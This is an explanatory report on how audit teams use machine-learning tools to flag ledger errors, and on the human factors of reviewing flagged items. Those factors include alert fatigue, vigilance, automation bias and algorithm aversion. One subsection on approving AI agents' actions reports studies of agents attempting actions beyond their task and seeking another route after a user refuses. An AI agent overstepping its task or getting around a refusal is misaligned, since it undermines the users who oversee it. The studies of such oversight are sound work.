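| 0.50 | 73% | 18% | 1,612 | 1,177 | 400 |

At a threshold of 0.50, 73% of the flagged records were known errors, but the program missed 82% of the known errors. At 0.10, it found far more of them but produced about 13,000 false alarms. The paper also gives a precision of 70%, rather than 73%, for what appears to be the same 0.50 threshold, but this difference changes the workload only slightly.

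Choosing a threshold has been compared to adjusting the volume of a car radio. The comparison suits internal auditors, who have some freedom to decide how to use their time. External auditors need enough evidence to support their opinion, so they cannot reduce the number of flagged items simply because they are busy.

The researchers also used SHAP values to show why the program flagged a record. These values divide a prediction among the variables that influenced it. For example, records from one employer and records of people with high salaries were more likely to receive a high probability. This could help an auditor decide where to begin, but SHAP values explain only the program's prediction, and the actual error may have a different cause. Svanberg and colleagues suggest that experienced auditors could judge the seriousness of a possible error from these values alone, but they did not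 test this.

The researchers think most of the errors in the register are still undiscovered. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors, in which case the true precision is higher than the table shows. The program may also be worse at finding errors unlike those people have already corrected, so its true recall could be lower. No auditors investigated the flagged records for the study, and the researchers had no figures for the cost of an investigation or the value of finding an error.

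The estimated probabilities also need checking before auditors rely on them to decide what to ignore. Among records with an estimate of about 30%, roughly 30% should turn out to be errors. The published figures combine all the records above each threshold, so they do not show whether this is true.

For most financial ledgers, the greatest obstacle is the amount of data the method needs. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 known errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against the method if the rate is below 0.5%. They think fraud is usually too rare for it. The company with a million entries has only 200 errors, a rate of 0.02%, and its auditors don't know which entries they are. Svanberg and colleagues claim that thresholding would have served the US county better than suspicion scores, but the county had only seven errors, far too few to train the program by their own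 criteria.

They consider rules adequate when a test produces fewer than 500 exceptions, the patterns are simple, or there is too little past data to train a program. An external audit team may often have too little data from one client. It could combine errors from several clients, but a program trained on data from shops might perform badly on a shipping company.

### Random sampling or ranking

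Suppose the team has 285 hours, enough to investigate 1,140 of the 10,178 items flagged at the lower threshold. A random selection would contain about 20 errors. If the team instead ranks the items by the test's score, the top 1,140 contain 140 errors, about seven times as many. These are the same items the higher threshold would flag.

The random selection is better for estimating the total number of errors. If 20 of its 1,140 items are wrong, the team can estimate that the full list of 10,178 contains about 180 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 270. The ranked items cannot be used for this estimate because the team chose them for being suspicious. Applying their 12.3% error rate to the full list would give about 1,250 errors, compared with about 180 from the random selection.

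Svanberg and colleagues reject random sampling as a way of setting priorities because a random sample contains, on average, the same proportion of errors as the list it came from. They acknowledge that it is simple, covers the whole data set and may fit auditing standards better. Their objection is strong for an internal audit department that wants to correct as many records as possible. But an external auditor must also reach a conclusion about the items nobody investigated, and a random sample is more useful for that.

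A team can combine the two methods, for example by investigating the top 1,140 items and then a random 300 of the remaining 9,038, which would add 75 hours. If none of the 300 were wrong, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 90 of the 9,038 were errors. In the example, 40 of them are errors, so the sample would probably contain one or two. The team would then have to consider how large the remaining errors might be and whether to investigate more items.

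Ranking by probability alone can also put a trivial item ahead of an important one. An entry with a 70% chance of a £50 error would come before one with a 5% chance of a £500,000 error. Multiplying each probability by the amount gives £35 and £25,000, which reverses the order. If the team has only suspicion scores rather than probabilities, it can investigate all the largest entries and rank the rest by score.

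## Staying attentive when most alarms are false

Even a queue short enough for a team to investigate consists mostly of false alarms. At the higher threshold in the million-entry example, 1,000 of the 1,140 flagged items are harmless, so an associate who cleared them all unread would be right about seven times out of eight. An associate who does read them soon learns that most are harmless, and she may then start to clear more of the real errors too, even though she could still recognise one.

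### Ability and readiness to act

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, distinguishes between a person's ability to tell errors from harmless items and their readiness to treat an item as an error. *How Do Reward Versus Penalty Framed Incentives Affect Diagnostic Performance in Auditing?* (Hong and Shields, 2022) applies it to the decision whether to test something further. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of real errors they pursue, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items they pursue. Every harmless item in the queue is already a false alarm by the tool, so the reviewer's false-alarm rate measures how often the reviewer repeats the tool's mistake.

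sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a positive criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to pursue items.

Suppose a reviewer's rates change during the busy season while the queue stays the same:

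| | First week | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.76 |
| Errors missed, out of 140 | 14 | 42 |
| Harmless items pursued, out of 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

Her misses have tripled because she now needs stronger suspicion before she acts. Her d′ is still near 2.6, which means she can tell false invoices from genuine ones as well as before, so a course on recognising them would do little for her.

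If missed errors and needless enquiries are equally bad, she has adapted well. Her total mistakes have fallen from 114 to 62. The best criterion in that case is ln(harmless items ÷ errors) ÷ d′, which for this queue is ln(1,000 ÷ 140) ÷ 2.57, or 0.76, and hers now matches it. But while she makes 80 fewer needless enquiries, she also misses 28 more errors. If one missed error does more damage than three needless enquiries, the firm was better off with her earlier habits.

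The formulas assume that the evidence for errors and for harmless items follows two normal curves of equal spread, which may not be true of real ledgers. They also treat a miss the same way whether the reviewer noticed nothing or noticed something and let it go. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes research by Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield that distinguishes sceptical judgement from sceptical action, where scepticism means a questioning attitude to evidence. An auditor may question an item and still not act on it.

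### Long periods of watching

The half-hour limit on visual attention that Bainbridge cited goes back to Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In the experiments he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank dial. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened about 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each of the later ones. Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement.

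Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long periods of monitoring. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995) pooled 42 studies and concluded that d′, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, falls during some tasks by an amount that depends on the task's demands. *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) replied that many of these falls could be changes in criterion, or how readily people respond. People in such experiments often give almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can barely drop. If they become more reluctant to respond, only their hit rate falls, which looks like lost ability. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found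 evidence for both explanations, and also for lapses in which people briefly stop attending.

Mackworth's half-hour does not show how long an audit associate can usefully investigate flagged items. She may spend 15 minutes or several hours on one item, and unlike a signal on a dial, the evidence does not vanish after a second, so she can return to it the next morning. The closest equivalent to watching the dial is probably her first pass through a long list, when she decides which items to examine closely.

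Mackworth's observers had to judge whatever the dial showed them, whereas an auditor can get more evidence, for example by asking the carrier for its delivery record. An auditor tired of false alarms may stop asking sooner. She then has less evidence, so her d′ may fall in addition to the change in her criterion.

### When there is little to find

How common errors are also affects how carefully people look. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background.

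| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Participants also gave up sooner when tools were rare. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people had often seen the tool just after pressing the key for "nothing there". When they let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images resembling luggage x-rays and reported that many misses remained.

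Wolfe and colleagues ran further experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), and traced the effect to participants' criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rather than their sensitivity (how well they could distinguish targets from non-targets). Participants behaved like the reviewer in the example above.

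Training does not remove the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports this tendency. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists from the clinic missed 12% when they read the same images in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer.

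*Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003) seems to contradict this. It found no significant change in accuracy when the prevalence of abnormal chest images varied between 2% and 28%. However, it measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the same kind of measure as Chatrath and colleagues' AUROC. This measure combines performance across all possible criteria, so a change in criterion alone would not alter it.

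These results probably carry over to auditors better than Mackworth's, because the radiologists were professionals who made one considered judgement at a time. Searching a picture still differs from tracing a sale through documents, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a ledger. But the direction of the effect gives teams another reason to set up a test well, since removing thousands of gift-card sales from the queue raises the share of real errors among the items that remain.

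### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Writers on alert fatigue, the loss of responsiveness that comes from too many alerts, often quote such figures. Override rates alone are weak evidence of alert fatigue, because doctors are right to override pointless alerts.

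In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) therefore checked whether overrides were justified. Doctors overrode 52.6% of the 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate, which would mean that doctors wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode both types at almost the same rate, a little under 80%, so the override rate could not show which type was dangerous to override.

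In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong and colleagues, 2018), reviewers considered about 82% of overrides of medication alerts appropriate. Actual or potential harm from drugs was about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined the cause of the fatigue. Clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder as the number of reminders per visit rose and as more of them were repeats. They did not grow steadily less responsive to a new alert in the months after its introduction. This suggests that volume and repetition cause the fatigue more than gradual boredom with alerts does.

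If an audit team clears 95% of its flagged items, the rate may reflect inattention or a badly configured tool. To find out, someone has to review a sample of cleared items of each type again, without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

### What false alarms do to auditors

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with practising auditors. They varied how often a data-analytic tool's red flags were false alarms and whether auditors received consistent rewards for scepticism. Auditors were less sceptical about red flags when the false-alarm rate was higher. Consistent rewards made them more sceptical, but not when false alarms were more common and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

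*The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022), a later literature review, describes the same experiment as evidence that consistent rewards can reduce the harm from false positives. That overstates the result, because the rewards failed in the condition that caused the harm. The experiment was also slow to reach a journal. A version of Brazel's curriculum vitae that includes articles from 2025 still lists it as a working paper in preparation for a third submission.

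The auditors in the experiment may have become careless, or they may have worked out, like the doctors who dismissed pointless allergy alerts, that spending another hour on a doubtful flag was unlikely to turn up anything. The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to the false-alarm rate, but whether they respond too strongly depends on how much harm a missed misstatement would do.

Auditors have personal reasons to become too wary of false alarms. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that supervisors gave lower ratings to auditors whose justified investigation used up time and found no misstatement than to those whose investigation found one. An auditor who expects such treatment will avoid false alarms more than misses. Mark Peecher, an accounting professor at the University of Illinois, told the Illinois News Bureau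 that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none and then learn not to "cry wolf".

Peecher and his colleagues tested whether auditors could detect deception by company executives. A prompt to look for deception helped very experienced auditors, but students given the same prompt did no better than chance. This is roughly what signal detection theory predicts. The experienced auditors already had the ability and needed prompting to use it, but a prompt could not give students an ability they had not yet acquired.

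Auditors also follow up less when they did not develop the test themselves. In an experiment publicised by North Carolina State University (NC State, 2025), auditors were given an analytic test with one red flag for fraud. Some were asked to imagine that they had developed the test, others that they had inherited it from a colleague. The experiment had 173 participants, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. NC State reported that those who imagined inheriting the test were less likely to follow up the red flag. The researchers attribute the gap to a weaker sense of ownership.

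Giving people who inherited the test a brief memo on how it had been developed reduced the effect. Such a memo takes little effort to write, and most associates will inherit their tests.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Supervising an AI agent creates a similar queue. The agent stops to ask whether it may run a command or change a file, and the user approves or refuses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. The paper is an argument and reports no new experiment, but it points out that users, unlike Mackworth's observers, are trying to get their own work done while they oversee the agent, and every prompt delays them.

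*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information users needed (a few reports fall into both groups). A prompt might show a command to run a set-up script but not what the script would do. Paying more attention would not have helped much in those cases. People tend to report problems rather than uneventful sessions, so these counts cannot show how often approval fails.

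In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent that sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Those who decided on each action as it came up allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. In an automatic mode, participants allowed 46% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

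A third group wrote rules in advance, saw only the actions that their rules referred back to them, and approved 67% of these. Because the rules had already filtered what they saw, this approval rate does not prove that writing rules makes people careless. However, among the first 94 participants, the rule-writing group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved actions one by one (95% interval roughly 10 to 40 points).

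None of this proves fatigue, because it doesn't show that approvals became less careful as the session went on. People may approve a bad action because they are tired, misunderstand it or want to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly says that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than from growing trust. It also notes that agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, so one refusal may not be enough to stop an action.

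If an agent asks an audit associate to approve each of 300 matched documents, the audit file will contain 300 approvals that may be worth very little. Fewer requests, each showing the two documents and how they differ, would give her decisions she can actually make. Her approval carries her name and a manager may review it, which could make her more careful than a programmer working alone, but these studies did not test that.

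### Breaks, feedback and rewards

There is good evidence that breaks and rotation help with continuous watching. In Mackworth's experiments, observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analysed four months of data from airport baggage screeners at work and found that detection fell during long, busy shifts, and that the decline appeared within the first ten minutes.

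Rotation is likely to benefit auditors less, and each replacement has to learn what the previous associate already knew. After three days on a retailer's returns, for example, an associate knows what a normal one looks like. Rotation seems most sensible for the quick first pass through a list. On longer investigations, the team could instead give the same associate a mixture of item types, so that she does not see 60 late postings in a row.

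Feedback addresses the criterion more directly. Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. People then kept a better criterion when targets became rare and feedback stopped. Several other attempts to change people's criterion had failed. In ordinary audit work, an associate finds out within the hour that a suspicion was groundless but may never hear about an error she cleared. An audit team could add practice with feedback by starting each session with 20 old items, half of them confirmed errors, and showing the answer after each.

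Evidence on rewarding auditors for investigating false alarms is mixed. NC State (2021) summarised an experiment by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer on rewards for "costly skepticism", a justified investigation that takes extra time and finds no misstatement. A reward could backfire because auditors saw it as better than they had expected and then avoided risk on the next task, becoming less sensitive to red flags and less willing to report serious ones to a manager. When a supervisor rewarded such investigations consistently, auditors became less cautious about their own position and more sceptical. A single bonus for investigating an invoice that turns out to be harmless may therefore do more harm than good.

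Even a consistent reward may change only the criterion. Hong and Shields showed 196 online participants, who were not auditors, pictures of 100 bags of red and white balls. All the bags were labeled "cooling", but 49 were heating bags, which tended to contain more red balls. Participants decided which bags to test. Half were offered $2 plus a $2 bonus if they got at least two-thirds of their decisions right. The others started with $4 and lost $2 if they fell short, so both groups received the same pay for the same performance.

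The analysis excluded 20 people whose answers contradicted each other. Among the rest, those who expected a bonus tested 54.7% of bags, compared with 50.1% in the penalty group. Most of the extra tests were false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 39.4% with the bonus and 33.8% with the penalty, while the difference in hits was not statistically significant. The published averages imply hit rates of about 71% and 67%, so the study does not rule out a modest gain in detection. Participants did not seem to notice that their criterion for testing a bag had shifted.

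About half of the bags were errors, far more than in any real queue. In a queue where 12% of the items are errors, the same increase in false alarms would waste even more time for each error found. The extra time may still be justified for a high-risk balance. A firm that offers rewards should base them on whether an investigation was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and should track both errors found and needless enquiries.

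### Planting errors in the queue

Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the x-ray image of a real passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. This measures performance and exposes screeners to threats more often. The mammogram study used a similar method in a working clinic.

An audit team could likewise plant errors by adding altered copies of genuine entries to the review list. The copies must never enter the client's ledger, and someone outside the review has to keep a register of them and remove them all before the team evaluates its results. The test also has to end once an associate decides to pursue a planted item, or she will call the client about a sale that never happened. Planted errors can therefore test whether she becomes suspicious, but not how well she would have investigated.

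Suppose a team plants 40 errors over a quarter and the reviewers catch 24. The observed hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The team can reject a claim that it catches 90% of errors like these, but it can't tell whether the true rate is nearer to half or to three-quarters. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 370 planted errors.

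Comparisons are even less certain. If the team introduces shorter sessions and catches 30 of the next 40, its hit rate rises by 15 points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 35. For an individual associate who catches 6 out of 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%, which is far too wide to use in a performance review.

The score also applies only to errors like the planted ones. If a manager plants crude duplicates, a high score doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a carefully disguised sale. The effect of planting also depends on how many real errors are in the queue. Forty planted errors would raise the share of errors in the queue of 1,140 only from 12% to 15%. In a queue with three real errors, reviewers would mostly be finding planted ones, and they might become less attentive once the planting stopped. To tell whether a low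 score comes from poor ability or a strict criterion, the team also needs the reviewers' false-alarm rate, which it can estimate from the ordinary items that later prove harmless.

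## Investigating a flagged item without deferring to the tool or to management

An associate who investigates a flagged item soon has the tool's reasons for the flag, sometimes with a written assessment, and an explanation from the client's staff of how the entry came about. Either account may be right, but if she simply accepts one, she has no evidence of her own.

An investigation of one item can follow six steps:

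1. Confirm that the data are right.
2. Read why the tool flagged the item.
3. Write down what a correct entry would look like.
4. Obtain evidence from outside the tool and from someone other than the person who made the entry.
5. Classify the result.
6. Ask whether the cause affects other entries.

No auditing standard prescribes exactly this sequence, but a reviewer can go wrong at every step, as an invented case illustrates.

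### A manual entry on 30 December

A pump manufacturer closes its books on 31 December, and materiality for its audit is £1 million. The billing system normally posts sales to the ledger automatically. But on 30 December, the finance manager records £640,000 of revenue by hand, with the description "Pumps to Harlow Water, billing system down". The audit tool flags the entry.

The finance manager's explanation for the manual entry is plausible and factually true, but the entry is still wrong. Sixteen pumps left for Harlow Water on 29 December while the billing system was closed for maintenance, so he recorded the sale himself. The company sent the invoice on 4 January and reversed the manual entry the same day to avoid counting the sale twice. Harlow Water paid on 28 January.

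The associate begins before she has heard the explanation. She traces the item from the tool back to the ledger and checks the amount, the date and the user. She also looks for a later reversal, which the tool would not show if it had received only the December entries. She finds one in January, but it corrects only next year's accounts. The £640,000 remains in this year's, so the reversal does not cancel the problem.

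The tool flagged the entry mainly because the finance manager, who rarely posts to revenue, posted it by hand just before the year end. A careless reviewer would treat these three reasons as a checklist. The maintenance explains the manual posting and the unusual user, and the dispatch on 29 December explains the date, so the reviewer could clear all three without asking when Harlow Water took control of the pumps. These explanations account only for why the entry was unusual, and an entry can be unusual for a good reason and still be wrong.

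The associate reads the contract before she reads the tool's written assessment or calls the finance manager. The price is £40,000 a pump, and control passes when Harlow Water signs for the pumps at its own site. She writes down that she expects 16 pumps at £40,000 each and a signature dated 31 December or earlier, and that without that signature there should be no revenue this year. The FRC likewise suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view to compare with a tool's output. If she had heard the explanation first, she might have written that the pumps should have left the factory by 31 December, and the dispatch note would then have met her expectation.

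She now opens the tool's assessment, which rates the entry as low concern because the amount matches the contract and the billing system was down. The tool took the outage from the description the finance manager had typed, so it doesn't independently confirm his explanation. The sales director may also be repeating what he told her. The associate therefore writes to the carrier and to Harlow Water, and both reply to her directly. Harlow Water signed for the pumps on 3 January.

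The payment on 28 January is good evidence that the sale was genuine, and another reviewer might have stopped there. But it does not show which year the revenue belongs to, because a customer who received the pumps on 3 January would also have paid for them.

The associate then has to classify what she has found:

| Result | What would support it | The pump entry |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | The entry differs from what the accounting rules require | Yes: the £640,000 belongs to next year |
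| Control deviation | Somebody did not follow a company procedure | Yes: a manual revenue entry above £100,000 needs a second approval beforehand, and this one got it on 6 January |
| Sign of fraud | There is evidence of intent, concealment or a motive | Unresolved: the entry lifted annual revenue from £79.7 million to £80.3 million, and managers earn a bonus at £80 million |
| False alarm | Independent evidence agrees with the written expectation | No |

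An item can belong in more than one row. A reviewer who calls this one a "timing difference" and closes it because £640,000 is below materiality has missed the late approval and the bonus. International auditing standards require auditors to keep a running total of misstatements that are not clearly trivial, and to consider whether any of them suggests fraud. The associate should take the bonus question to her manager and the engagement partner instead of deciding for herself whether the finance manager is honest.

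The associate asks why the finance manager thought 29 December was the right date, because the error may not be limited to the two days when the billing system was closed. The billing system records every sale at dispatch, and the manager had followed the same rule by hand. The carrier's records show two other deliveries, worth £180,000 and £230,000, that left on 24 December and arrived on 2 January under contracts with the same terms. The tool had not flagged them because the billing system posted them in the usual way. Together, the three sales overstate revenue by £1.05 million, which is above materiality. The discovery makes an innocent mistake more likely, but it does not explain the late approval.

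### What the American rules require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis in June 2024, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them that August. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for many companies they first apply to the audit of the 2026 accounts.

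The amendments concern auditors who set criteria to pick out items for further investigation while testing for misstatements. These auditors must consider whether the items:

- contradict the evidence behind the original risk assessment
- point to a risk of material misstatement that the team had not identified
- represent a misstatement or indicate a weakness in a control
- give any other reason to change the risk assessment or the planned work.

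If the pump manufacturer were listed in New York, its auditors would have to consider what further work to do beyond correcting the £640,000, because the billing system's use of dispatch dates is a newly discovered risk.

The amendments also cover outside information that a company passes to its auditors electronically, such as a carrier's delivery record. The auditors must understand the source of the information and how the company handled it. They must also test either whether the company changed the information or whether its controls over it work. An associate who gets the record directly from the carrier avoids much of this work.

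The PCAOB does not require a written expectation for each item, but under its existing standard on audit evidence, asking the company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about a significant part of the accounts. The finance manager's explanation would therefore not be enough even if the associate had no reason to doubt it.

### Following the tool too readily

Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or on the absence of a flag, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Examples would be accepting the "low concern" rating for the pump entry, or treating the lack of a flag on the two other deliveries as proof that they were correct. The second error needs different checks from the first.

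In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate warrants. They found automation bias in experts and novices, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention, and practice alone did not overcome it. Much of the research came from cockpits and control rooms, but an audit associate with 40 other items to close also has competing tasks.

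Training cannot prevent automation bias, but it can still have an effect. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the program make mistakes during training, and they later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. Even so, 5 of the 24 participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

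Expertise also seems to reduce the bias without removing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. An engagement partner would probably resist a wrong assessment from the tool better than a new associate would, but it could still mislead her.

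Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of the accountants' institute ICAEW, thinks the FRC gives automation bias too little space in its AI guidance. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he complains that the topic gets "just a single paragraph, on Page 35", which he considers tiny beside the detail on process and compliance. He worries about the long-term effect on professional judgement.

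The count is a little unfair, because the FRC mentions automation bias in at least five places. But all the mentions are brief, and in most of them the FRC only asks staff to be aware of the risk. It recommends teaching auditors "strategies for avoiding it" without listing any, although its suggestion of an independent view is one. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, reminders will not be enough, and longer ones would not help much either.

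### Discounting what the tool finds

Auditors can also give an AI system's advice too little weight. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to give the same advice less weight when it comes from a computer than when it comes from a person. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues tested it on auditors in *Man Versus Machine* (2022).

An earlier working paper from the project, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They imagined auditing a bank's allowance for loan losses, the sum it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Evidence from their firm suggested that the allowance was too low and that earnings were overstated by $28 million. The firm had used three price indices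 to value the property securing the loans, while management had used only the two that gave the highest values.

All the seniors saw the same evidence from the firm, but half read that it came from the firm's human valuation specialists and half that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The researchers also varied how management had reached its figure. In one version, management applied market data uniformly to every property. In the other, it relied on the judgement of loan officers, who used various methods. Each senior then proposed an adjustment to the allowance. The averages below appear to be in millions of dollars.

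| Source of the firm's evidence | Management used a uniform method | Management relied on loan officers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 19.81 | 22.13 |
| AI system | 11.20 | 19.94 |

When management used a uniform method that looked orderly, seniors who received evidence from the AI system proposed 40% of the possible adjustment, while those who received it from specialists proposed 71%. When management relied on loan officers, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. But the uniform method could be just as biased, because management had chosen which indices to apply.

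The seniors did not regard the AI system as unreliable. When asked whether their firm considered the source credible, they gave the system 5.61 out of 7 and the specialists 5.92, scores that were not significantly different. They also rated the uniform method more highly whether the firm's evidence came from people or from software. The difference arose when they proposed an adjustment based on that opinion, so a survey about trust in AI would probably have missed it.

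The dependence on management's method is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers excluded 29 seniors who misremembered a key detail of the case. When all 199 seniors were included, the combined effect of source and method was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and auditors who use such systems every week may react differently.

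Later experiments have mostly changed the conditions instead of repeating the study. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found signs of algorithm aversion when the explanation accompanying the evidence was less specific. In an experiment by Commerford and Ulla, described in Gies Business' *Study* (2025), experienced auditors valuing a patent relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on a fixed one, especially when the value was very uncertain. Auditors therefore resist some kinds of AI evidence less than others.

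Resistance may also come from auditors' doubts about themselves. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Some wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest, and then all of them received good advice that relied heavily on AI. Those who had written about a weakness discounted it much more. According to the researchers' own account, published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), these auditors also considered the specialist who gave the advice less competent, although the specialist's qualifications were the same for everyone. In the second experiment, auditors who had written about a strength gave the advice more weight than a neutral group did. This was an improvement because the advice was good, but the exercise would do harm if confidence also makes auditors more willing to follow bad advice.

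In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies that use AI accepted a patent value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when that figure came from an AI system than when it came from a person. An audit team that softens an AI-based adjustment because it expects such a client to argue may be giving way for no reason.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both favour management. An associate can leave £640,000 in the wrong year either by following the tool when it rates the pump entry as low concern, or by preferring the finance manager's neat calculation when the tool rates the entry as a probable error. A firm cannot correct both mistakes by telling staff to trust the tool more or to trust it less.

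A tool's reputation can have a similar effect. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports that researchers found the perceived sophistication of a data-analytic tool can bias auditors. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had not been sensitive enough to evidence of misstatement. A manager can easily give such a warning, but it may lose its force if repeated on every audit.

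### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

Writing down an expectation first is a simple way to make a reviewer think before the tool influences her. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related ideas with 199 people. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group answered before seeing the advice, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. Other participants received the advice and an explanation straight away.

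The three designs that interrupted people reduced their reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and explanation at once. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking gained more than others. The main comparison combined the three designs, so it is weaker evidence for having people answer before they see the advice than for slowing them down in general. The task was also choosing ingredients, so the results may not apply to auditing revenue.

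*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a disadvantage in recording a provisional answer before seeing an AI's. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read x-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them less open to advice, even when it was good.

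The remedy for automation bias could therefore make algorithm aversion worse. An audit team can reduce this risk by having the associate write down what evidence would settle the question rather than whether she thinks the entry is correct. In her note on the pumps, she lists a signature and a date, so she has no verdict to defend if the tool's assessment differs. If her written expectation and the tool's assessment conflict, she should have to get more evidence or ask a colleague before closing the item. Neither experiment tested this arrangement.

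At five minutes an item, writing expectations for the 1,140 items in the million-entry example would also add 95 hours to the 285-hour budget. A team might reserve written expectations for large entries, manual entries and any item where management's explanation is the main evidence.

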